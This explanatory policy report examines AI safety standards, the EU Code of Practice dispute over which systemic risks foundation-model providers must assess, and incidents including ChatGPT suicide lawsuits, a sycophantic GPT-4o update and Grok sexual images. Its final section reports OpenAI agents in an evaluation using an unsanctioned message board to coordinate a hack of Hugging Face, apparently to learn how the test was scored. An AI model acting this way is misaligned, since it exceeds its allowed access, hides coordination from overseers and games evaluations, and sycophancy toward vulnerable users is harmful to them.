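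Appia intends to turn general standards, such as those from ISO/IEC, into criteria that an assessor can check. Its specifications will have two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" will cover what a system has to achieve, and "Assessment Enablement" will cover how to evaluate it. The specifications will be modular, so a company will use only the modules relevant to its work. A firm that only builds an app, for example, would skip the modules on training a model.

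Once a developer has shown that its model meets the relevant specifications, companies further down the supply chain can rely on that evidence. The Appia Foundation calls this "evidence pass-through". It says that each company is still accountable for its own role and its own use of the model, and that meeting a specification does not by itself mean a company complies with the law.

So far Appia has published a white paper and an account of its design, but according to its website, members are still drafting the specifications. The steering committee will decide whether Appia develops assessment schemes of its own. Appia also plans an advisory board to bring in academics, governments and civil society.

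Appia's scope could be broad. Its executive director, Craig Shank, mentioned AI systems that make decisions about loans, schools and jobs in explaining why people need such criteria. But Appia builds on other organisations' standards, so if none of those standards addresses teenagers' emotional dependence on chatbots, Appia's members will have little to base a test on unless they write the requirement themselves.

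To reuse evidence, people also need to know how the assessors obtained it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists details that outside assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, and the checks on the results. An app developer needs these details to judge whether a test of the model applies to its own product.

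### Five risks in a tutoring app

Suppose a small company uses another firm's foundation model to make a tutoring app for pupils aged 13 to 17. The app explains homework, marks essays and remembers each pupil's earlier work.

The two firms look for risks in different ways. The model's developer uses threat modelling, which works through how different people might use the model to cause harm. It finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The app company asks how each function of the app could go wrong, as engineers do in a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant. For example, a pupil might write about wanting to die and the app might only correct her grammar. Teachers warn that the app may mark pupils unfairly if English is their second language. A lawyer points out that the stored essays contain details about pupils' health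 and families.

Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have done little to study how well such engineering techniques work for frontier AI. The techniques may be easier to use on the app because it has only a few functions to examine.

The table shows one reasonable way to treat the five risks.

| Risk | Selection | Main responsibility | Depth of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Meets all four criteria | Model developer | Test and strict limit before release |
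| Cyberattack | Meets all four criteria | Model developer | Test and strict limit before release |
| Self-harm | Irreversible, and severe for each pupil affected | App company, with help from the model developer | Test and strict limit before launch |
| Biased marking | Measurable, but teachers can usually correct it | App company | Prescribed test and published results |
| Privacy loss | Hard to reverse, but only partly measurable | Both | Assessment, with limits left to privacy law |

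The app company relies on the developer's evidence on the risks of biological misuse and cyberattack, since it is unlikely to employ a virologist. It still has to keep the model's safeguards in place and report serious problems to the developer. If it trains the model further on its own material, it can no longer assume the original evidence applies. Barrett and colleagues warn that such models often have abilities the original lacked. The app company also has to protect its own systems from intruders, and it can use ordinary security standards to do so.

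Whether self-harm counts as a severe risk depends on how severity is defined. A single pupil's death would not be a catastrophe on the scale that OpenAI and Meta use. A standard for tutoring apps could reasonably use a different scale, since Guide 51 calls for special consideration of products that children use. The app company knows the pupils' ages and could have alerts sent to a school counsellor. The model's developer can help by training the model to respond better in every product built on it.

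Setting the limit for self-harm would still be difficult. Suppose the standard allows unsafe replies in no more than 5 out of 1,000 test conversations about suicide. If the app has 200,000 pupils and 1 percent of them raise the subject once a year, there would be 2,000 such conversations a year. About 10 pupils a year would get an unsafe reply, assuming the app performs at the limit and the tests resemble real conversations. The committee would have to decide whether that was tolerable.

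To check for biased marking, the company could compare the app's marks on 500 essays with the marks several teachers have already given them. Suppose the app agrees with the teachers on average for native speakers but gives second-language writers three points less than the teachers do. The company would publish that gap and try to reduce it. A strict limit seems unnecessary for homework, because a teacher can mark the essay again. If the marks decided who got into university, the harm would be more severe and harder to reverse, so the standard should include a limit. If many schools used apps built on the same model, the model's developer should also check for the bias, because it could affect pupils in all of them.

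Both firms have privacy duties. The developer can test whether the model recites personal data from its training material, and the app company controls how long it keeps pupils' essays. The self-harm safeguard makes privacy harder to protect, because software, and perhaps staff, must examine private messages to detect a pupil in danger. ISO/IEC's guide warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. The self-harm requirement should therefore also restrict who can see the alerts.

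In this example, all five risks get some attention, but only three get a strict safety limit. Two of those, biological misuse and cyberattack, would be on most short lists of risks. The third limit, on self-harm, applies mainly to the app, so the model's developer could still release the model for other uses.

### If nobody writes the product standard

Much of this treatment depends on a standard for tutoring apps that might never be written. Drafting one would take time from people who understand both education and AI, and small education companies can spare less of that time than large AI developers can. If nobody writes standards for specific products, the middle position could amount to a short list of risks and a promise that someone else will deal with the rest.

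There is some reason to expect this. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their profile does not provide all the guidance a particular sector may need. The Berkeley centre published another profile in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), but that profile covers AI agents in general. Appia's initial members include large industrial and technology companies, but none that works mainly in education.

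Supporters can reply that the basic standard should contain a default rule, like the general safety requirement in the EU's toy law. The rule could require the app company to assess every risk itself until a product standard exists. This would at least make the company responsible, but a small company might not know how to design a good test for self-harm risks.

Where no product standard exists, the standard for foundation models could require a model's developer to assume that the most vulnerable foreseeable users will use the model. This would give large developers a reason to help pay for the missing standards, but adults might get an unnecessarily restricted model until those standards exist.

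### If only the selected risks get money

A failed test for biological misuse can delay the release of a valuable model, while an unfinished study of biased marking may not. Managers who have to choose which to fund will probably choose the biological test, even if the standard requires both.

Risks without limits could get less money, so researchers would collect less evidence about them. At the next review, the committee would have little basis for setting limits for any of them, and the list of risks with limits would stay much the same.

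*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no provider except Meta committed in its safety framework to scanning for new risks after deployment or to adding them to its risk models. Companies may do some of this work without promising to, but then outsiders have no commitment to hold them to.

The best reply is to make the search for risks itself a condition of release. The Berkeley profile comes close, because it says developers should check each priority step, including the search, when they decide whether to proceed. A mandatory standard could go further by blocking release until the developer completes the search. It could also require the developer to record why it did not select a given risk and what evidence would make it reconsider, such as a certain number of complaints from schools.

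This would protect some money for the wider search, but a company could still fill in the forms and learn very little. Outside assessors would have to examine the work, and someone would have to pay them.

### If a risk falls between two firms

Barrett and colleagues would give each task to firms that have enough information or ability to do something useful, or substantially more of either than other firms have. This works well when one firm is clearly better placed, as with training data, which only the model's developer can easily check. The risk of self-harm is harder to assign, because the developer understands the model while the app company understands the pupils. Each could honestly believe the other was better placed to handle it.

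Reusing evidence could make this worse. Suppose the developer tested the model's replies about suicide in short conversations with adults, but the app's users are teenagers who may talk to it for months, and it remembers what they said before. The developer's results could be accurate but still a poor guide to how the app will behave. If the app company relied on them, nobody would have tested how the app responds to teenagers over months of conversation.

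One remedy is for the developer to state which users, languages, tools and lengths of conversation its tests covered. The app company could rely on the results within those conditions and would have to run its own tests outside them. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers tell downstream firms about the model's known limits and about incidents, including near misses, and that downstream firms report critical flaws that could affect other products.

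Conditions only help with differences that somebody has noticed. A hazard may arise from a combination that neither firm considered, such as a sympathetic tone and a long memory. The standard should therefore require the app company to test the finished app, even if every component has passed its tests. That could be expensive for a small company, but the model's developer cannot do it alone because it may never see the finished app.

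## Must the harm come from the model? The dispute over the EU Code of Practice

The EU has already had to decide how much responsibility a foundation model's maker should take for harms that appear in other firms' products. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable models, but only for "systemic risks". Whether discrimination or loss of privacy is a systemic risk depends on a few words in the Act's definition. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice read those words narrowly, and the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected.

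The Code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in another way. But following the Code is the simplest way to show compliance, so its list of risks is likely to influence what the largest developers test for.

### Two readings of the AI Act

EU law calls a foundation model a general-purpose AI model. It falls under the extra rules if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53, has such capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model with an equivalent impact, based partly on how many people use it. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must then assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks.

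Article 3(65), which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes in full, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society;
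- it can spread at scale from the model to the products that use it.

The dispute is about the first condition. On the narrow reading, the risk has to come from abilities that only the most advanced models have. Help with designing a pathogen would qualify if weaker models could not provide it. Bias against women usually would not, because much weaker models are biased too.

On the broad reading, high-impact capabilities mainly determine which models fall under the rules. Once a model is covered, its provider must assess any large-scale harm the model could do to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, including harm that depends on how other firms use it.

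The recitals, which help people interpret the Act but cannot override its articles, contain support for both sides. Recital 110, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the risks that need attention, and states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports the narrow reading by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the same sentence allows the Commission to classify a model because of its reach.

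The narrow reading fits the definition better, since the broad one makes the words "specific to" nearly redundant. But it gives odd results for a model designated because it has many users. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 used too little computing power to meet the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its many users. On the narrow reading, DeepSeek would then have to look for risks from R1's most advanced abilities but could ignore privacy and bias, the risks most likely to grow with the number of users.

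"Specific to" might also mean "characteristic of" rather than "found only in". That reading would include an old harm that capable models make much worse. Only the EU's courts can settle the question definitively.

### From six compulsory risks to four

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and around 1,000 people and organisations took part. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft listed six compulsory risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters asked for advice on sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

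A month later, the second draft combined automated research with loss of human oversight, which left five kinds of risk. It kept large-scale illegal discrimination and gave as one example a model that passes discriminatory patterns to many products built on it. Providers would have had to define an unacceptable level for every systemic risk they identified, including discrimination.

The drafters said they chose the five risks by considering the legal definition, how fast a harm could occur, whether it could set off others, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could do great damage. They also considered whether a model's provider could assess the risk, and accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. Much discrimination in downstream products fits that description.

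The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. It required providers to define risk tiers (levels of risk that trigger a response) only for the four risks that remained compulsory. The final Code, released on 10 July 2025, kept those four but replaced the optional list with a duty to search for other risks.

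| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Candidate in a compulsory search |
| Loss of privacy | Suggested | Must be considered | Optional | Candidate in a compulsory search |
| Sexual images of children or without consent | Open question | Must be considered | Optional | Candidate in a compulsory search |

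### How the final Code finds other risks

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the final Code that deals with systemic risk. Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code must do the following:

1. List risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It draws on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.
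2. Examine the nature and sources of each risk on the list, using evidence such as incident records, research on similar models and information from the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules.
3. Decide which of these risks are systemic.
4. Add the four specified risks, whatever the search has found.
5. Write scenarios for each risk that remains, test the model, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.
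6. Decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if all of them are.

The provider chooses the limit for each systemic risk. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For any other systemic risk, it can use a different acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

Discrimination is therefore on the first list, but it may be removed at the second step. There, the Code describes three characteristics as essential, and the first is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, along with features such as speed and irreversibility. The final Code widened the range of risks to consider at first, but it kept the narrow reading as a test for which ones remain.

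A provider could still argue that discrimination passes this filter. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes discriminatory bias and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. Someone who found that a model's bias grew with its abilities would have a good case for including discrimination. But the provider decides whether to include it, and adding another risk means more testing and possibly a delayed release.

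Even so, the procedure requires more of companies than many of their own frameworks did. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that providers must consider a model's tendencies, such as hallucination, and its access to tools, as well as its capabilities. The procedure is also stricter than the third draft in one respect, because any additional risk that a provider classes as systemic now needs an acceptance criterion.

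### Why the drafters narrowed the list

The drafters' main legal reason was the definition. In a statement published with the final Code, the chairs wrote that the definition's core component was a risk specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to clarify that the duties covered only risks specific to the frontier.

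That would keep the work manageable for companies and regulators. But the Commission can limit the number of companies without limiting the number of risks. It could raise the computing threshold, as the chairs also suggested, and still ask the ten or so companies above it to assess discrimination.

The drafters' second reason was that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes their examples: the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems, EU data protection law, and two laws on large digital companies (the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act).

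CDT makes a strong case that these laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. The Digital Markets Act requires no such assessment. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. A product that uses a model with systemic risk can also fall outside the AI Act's stricter rules for products.

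The drafters also wanted compliance to be easy for companies that already had safety frameworks. In *Civil society's urgent warning*, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups (2025) replied that all but one of the industry frameworks the drafters cited made no serious attempt to deal with human rights or child sexual abuse. Borrowing from those frameworks made the Code more familiar to companies but also carried over the frameworks' omissions.

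### Objections from the Act's negotiators and civil society

In March 2025 the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. The signatories included members of the European Parliament from four political groups and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the EU Council. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) said that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement, and they asked her to reject the Code if necessary.

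They mainly argued that the drafters had confused the test for choosing models with the risks that providers must then assess. This argument is only partly convincing, because the phrase about high-impact capabilities also appears in the definition of the risks, and the letter omits it when quoting that definition. The negotiators' account is good evidence of what they intended, but a court would start with the text.

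Their warning about legal uncertainty was better supported. The Code cannot change the Act, so if a court adopted the broad reading, a provider that had followed the Code might have assessed fewer risks than the Act requires.

CDT found another tension in the Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report mass discrimination after it happened, even if it didn't have to look for that risk beforehand.

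The critics' best argument, which does not depend on the definition, is that a harm can come from a model without coming from its advanced capabilities. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe how researchers found sexual abuse images of children in LAION-5B, a collection of pictures used to train image generators. The researchers could find them only because the collection was open, and most training data are not. A provider is often the only one able to check its data and remove such images, but less advanced models can reproduce them too. The narrow reading can therefore excuse the only company able to act. The EU has banned AI systems that generate such images since December 2026, but banning the finished system does not remove the images from the training data.

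Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, which regulators check for safety once instead of certifying every car that uses them. The comparison works well for flaws such as contaminated training data, but less well for harms that depend on the product, because inspecting an engine doesn't show whether the car's brakes are adequate.

The civil society groups also worried about who would choose which risks to assess. Under the third draft, outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, and providers could argue that they did not have to tell downstream firms about any others. The final Code required providers to search for risks, which answers part of this complaint, but providers still choose which ones to assess.

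### Hugging Face's objection to the compulsory risks

Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for sharing and download, thought the compulsory list was mistaken. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (December 2024) criticised the Code's first draft for following the priorities of a few large developers. The staff expected most large-scale harm to come from companies using immature AI in unsuitable places. For example, AI-written code might fail and cause a worldwide computer outage, or an agency might rely on a model's faulty summary of someone's history when deciding on unemployment benefits.

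They proposed three groups of risks instead: unsuitable use in critical settings, threats to information security from the large-scale use of personal data, and existing abuse that AI makes much easier. This list is based on how harms occur, so it can include harms that don't require exceptional ability. Independent researchers would do much of the work, using information developers would have to provide.

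Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) assessed the third draft's four compulsory risks separately. Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable. It objected to making CBRN weapons compulsory because a recent study had found no immediate risk from current models, and to making manipulation compulsory because developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It suggested moving these last three risks to the optional list, at least until the next review in two years.

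The staff objected partly because of cost. A large company can produce its own results on a poorly understood risk, but small or open developers rely on shared methods, and there was no scientific consensus on which to base methods for these risks. The staff also doubted that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, since small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best ones.

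Their view of loss of control is out of date, because OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's own platform in July 2026, as Gao (高雅, 2026) reported for Yicai. The objection to manipulation has held up better. The Code requires tiers for manipulation risk, but OpenAI has not yet set any. Companies that signed the Code were still discussing manipulation scenarios at a Commission taskforce, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

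The final Code lets small developers put less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help. Any provider can also follow a lighter procedure for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one already assessed, if the provider knows enough about the earlier model. This should help a small team building on an open model, but not a team whose closest comparison is a rival's secret model.

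Hugging Face and the civil society groups agreed that the Code neglected harms from ordinary use, but they proposed different remedies. The groups wanted the Code to require developers to assess more risks at the level of the model, while Hugging Face wanted fewer such requirements and more research on how people use models.

### A biased hiring tool under both readings

Suppose a software company uses another firm's foundation model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to employers. To check for bias, the company submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The tool shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. When the company repeats the test with a different model, the gap falls from 60 to 5. This suggests that the original model causes most of the bias, though the company's instructions to the model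 may also contribute.

| Firm | What it could detect | What it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Bias in general hiring tests; problems in the training data | The training data and the model, for every product at once |
| Maker of the hiring tool | Bias in the tool's actual rankings | Its instructions, the information the model sees, or the choice of model |
| Employer | Patterns among its own applicants, if there are enough of them | Whether it uses the tool, and whether staff check the rankings |

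The toolmaker is best placed to find the bias because it knows how the tool ranks people. It can hide applicants' names, but the model may still infer sex from other details in a CV. It can switch models, but the alternatives may be biased in other ways. A correction by the model's provider might not work in every tool.

On the narrow reading, the provider probably has no duty to assess this bias, because older and weaker models would also rank women lower. Its main duty is to give information to the toolmaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that downstream firms should receive the model's documentation within 14 days. CDT complained that the third draft did not require this information to include the steps a provider had taken to detect bias.

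Most of the responsibility then falls on the toolmaker and the employer. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027. CDT argues that even these rules may not cover the problem, because the toolmaker has to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. This argument seems too pessimistic for hiring, since hiding names and choosing a different model are design decisions. But if every suitable model had the same bias, the toolmaker could do little about its cause.

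On the broad reading, the provider would have to test for large-scale discrimination, decide how much was acceptable, reduce anything above that level and answer to the AI Office. The toolmaker would still have its own duties. On either reading, a rejected applicant would normally bring a discrimination claim against the employer, since the Code gives her no claim against the provider.

There is evidence that bias can pass even the narrow test. CDT cites research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If greater ability makes a bias worse, or harder to notice, the harm has some connection to high-impact capabilities. One line of research on one dialect doesn't establish this for hiring in general, but it justifies requiring a provider to check before it drops the risk from its list.

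The second draft's distinction between assessing a risk and reducing it suits this case. The provider could run general hiring tests and tell toolmakers what it found, while the toolmaker would have to keep the gap in its rankings within a limit. Each firm would then have a task it can do, and the provider would not have to guarantee the fairness of products it has never seen.

### What providers and the AI Office have done since

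The leading companies' published frameworks show little sign that the companies looked beyond the four risks the Code specifies. The frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no category for discrimination, privacy or mental health. Some have extra categories, such as automated AI research, but the Code counts these under loss of control.

The companies may still have considered such risks. The Code requires them to search for risks from each model, and they send the results to the AI Office in a report that the public may not see. Companies also study some of these harms under other policies. But outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks which risks a company listed and then rejected, or why.

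The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Gao reports that downstream firms can now complain to the AI Office about a provider's failings, such as poor documentation. The maker of the hiring tool could complain if the model's provider withheld information the maker was entitled to.

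The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one about the safety and risks of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

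Security incidents seem to have shaped the first set. Brando Benifei, who had signed the negotiators' letter, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

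A request about safety could still extend to discrimination or privacy. The AI Office could ask each provider for the full list of risks it compiled under the Code and its reasons for rejecting any of them. The answers would show how companies interpret "specific to". The subjects of the requests made public so far are too general to show whether the AI Office has asked for this. The AI Office may also have to choose its questions carefully, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

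## What incidents show about harms outside the short lists

The AI Office's first questions seem to have followed security incidents, and both sides of the argument over breadth cite incidents too. Supporters of broad standards say short lists miss harms that people suffer, while supporters of short lists reply that other laws deal with whatever is left out. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 help test these claims: the suicides and delusions that families and users blame on ChatGPT, the sexual images that people made with the chatbot Grok, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In each case, it matters whether the developer had named the risk, tested for it, or gone ahead knowing about it.

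### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death and written his suicide note. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) summarises this case and several later ones. Zane Shamblin, 23, repeatedly told ChatGPT that he had a gun, and it allegedly answered that it was not there to stop him. Allan Brooks, who never finished high school, spent weeks believing ChatGPT's assurances that his mathematical discovery broke modern encryption. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their exchanges.

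Chat logs can show what the model wrote, but it is much harder to prove that someone would have lived, or stayed well, if it had written something else. Most of the causal claims in the lawsuits are still unproven.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state relies on product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices, and wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13. In September a federal judge returned the case to a state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether Florida's claims were valid.

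Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The states have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, so these are not eight independent investigations. There are also dozens of private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

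The states raised harm to users and loss of control together. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accused OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked into other firms. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

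OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may predate that release. But the group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

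Existing law does reach these harms, but slowly. The closest precedent is the states' litigation against Meta over children's use of social media, which began in 2023 and ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement. Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures, but its competitors did not have to adopt them. Unlike a lawsuit, a safety standard could apply to every developer and take effect before release.

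### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covered none of these harms. But OpenAI also ran other tests before releasing a model, and an embarrassing failure that month led it to describe those tests in unusual detail.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but that no test before launch tracked it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers felt the model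 was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because a small trial suggested that users liked it.

This update cannot explain Raine's death, because he died about two weeks before its release. The other versions of GPT-4o may still have been too agreeable, as Florida alleges, but OpenAI's admission about one update is only indirect evidence of that.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for the original GPT-4o into a week in 2024 to launch it before a Google product. Even if this is true, it does not show that more time would have protected Raine or Brooks. The team that reportedly felt rushed evaluates catastrophic risks. It could have spent several more weeks testing whether the model would help with weapons without learning anything about emotional dependence.

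In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its standard tests for new models to cover emotional reliance and conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It already tested for self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for ChatGPT's default model before and after an update on 3 October. Each score is the share of responses in which an automated grader found no violation of OpenAI's rules.

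| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: user shows intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: user wants instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusion, psychosis or mania (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The new tests did not exist when the August model launched, so OpenAI ran them on it later. The low scores make that model's behaviour in ordinary use look worse than it was, because OpenAI built the tests around difficult cases that its models were getting wrong. The later scores may make the new model look better than it is, because OpenAI had trained it towards the same definitions of a good answer that the tests use. Still, since OpenAI could improve this much within weeks, it could probably have made some of the improvement earlier if it had been measuring the problem.

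When OpenAI launched GPT-5, before Raine's parents sued, it said it was developing better tests for emotional distress. The lawsuits may have sped up this work, but they did not start it. OpenAI has since reported further gains. For example, it found that giving GPT-5.5 Instant more context about earlier warning signs improved its safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. Georgetown Law (2025) questioned how independent the clinicians who advised OpenAI were, and noted the company's warning that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

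### Sexual images and the EU ban

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in ordinary photographs. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* gives a figure of around 23,000 sexual abuse images of children in 11 days. This figure appears to be a campaign group's extrapolation from a sample, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

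xAI, which develops Grok, had published a risk management framework in August 2025 that dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Sexual images were outside it. But xAI's terms of use already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and the company had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which gives sexual images made without consent as an example of a risk to consider. In mid-January X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. If the company could do that within weeks of the outcry, it could probably have done it before offering the feature.

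European law offered some means of acting against Grok, but far fewer against the many other "nudification" tools. In January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. That law covers online platforms and search engines, and a stand-alone nudification app may be neither, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. National laws also had gaps. In Germany, making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent was not yet a crime in itself, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law".

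EU legislators filled this gap by amending the AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new text, which prohibits selling or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

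The ban covers apps whose purpose is to undress people. It also applies to systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This second category is the one that matters for a general-purpose chatbot like Grok. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. National authorities will have to decide what is enough, and a technical standard could help them.

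Supporters of a short list can fairly say that legislators dealt with this harm through a specific law, without adding it to any company's framework for catastrophic risks. But the law began to apply about 11 months after the Grok images appeared. One day later, on 3 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge a ban, but this suggests that some operators will have to be forced to comply, and those operators would have ignored a voluntary safety standard too.

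### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cyberattack and loss of control are on most short lists, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved both. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. Investigators working for METR (2026), an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, whereas early accounts held that they were trying to steal its solutions.

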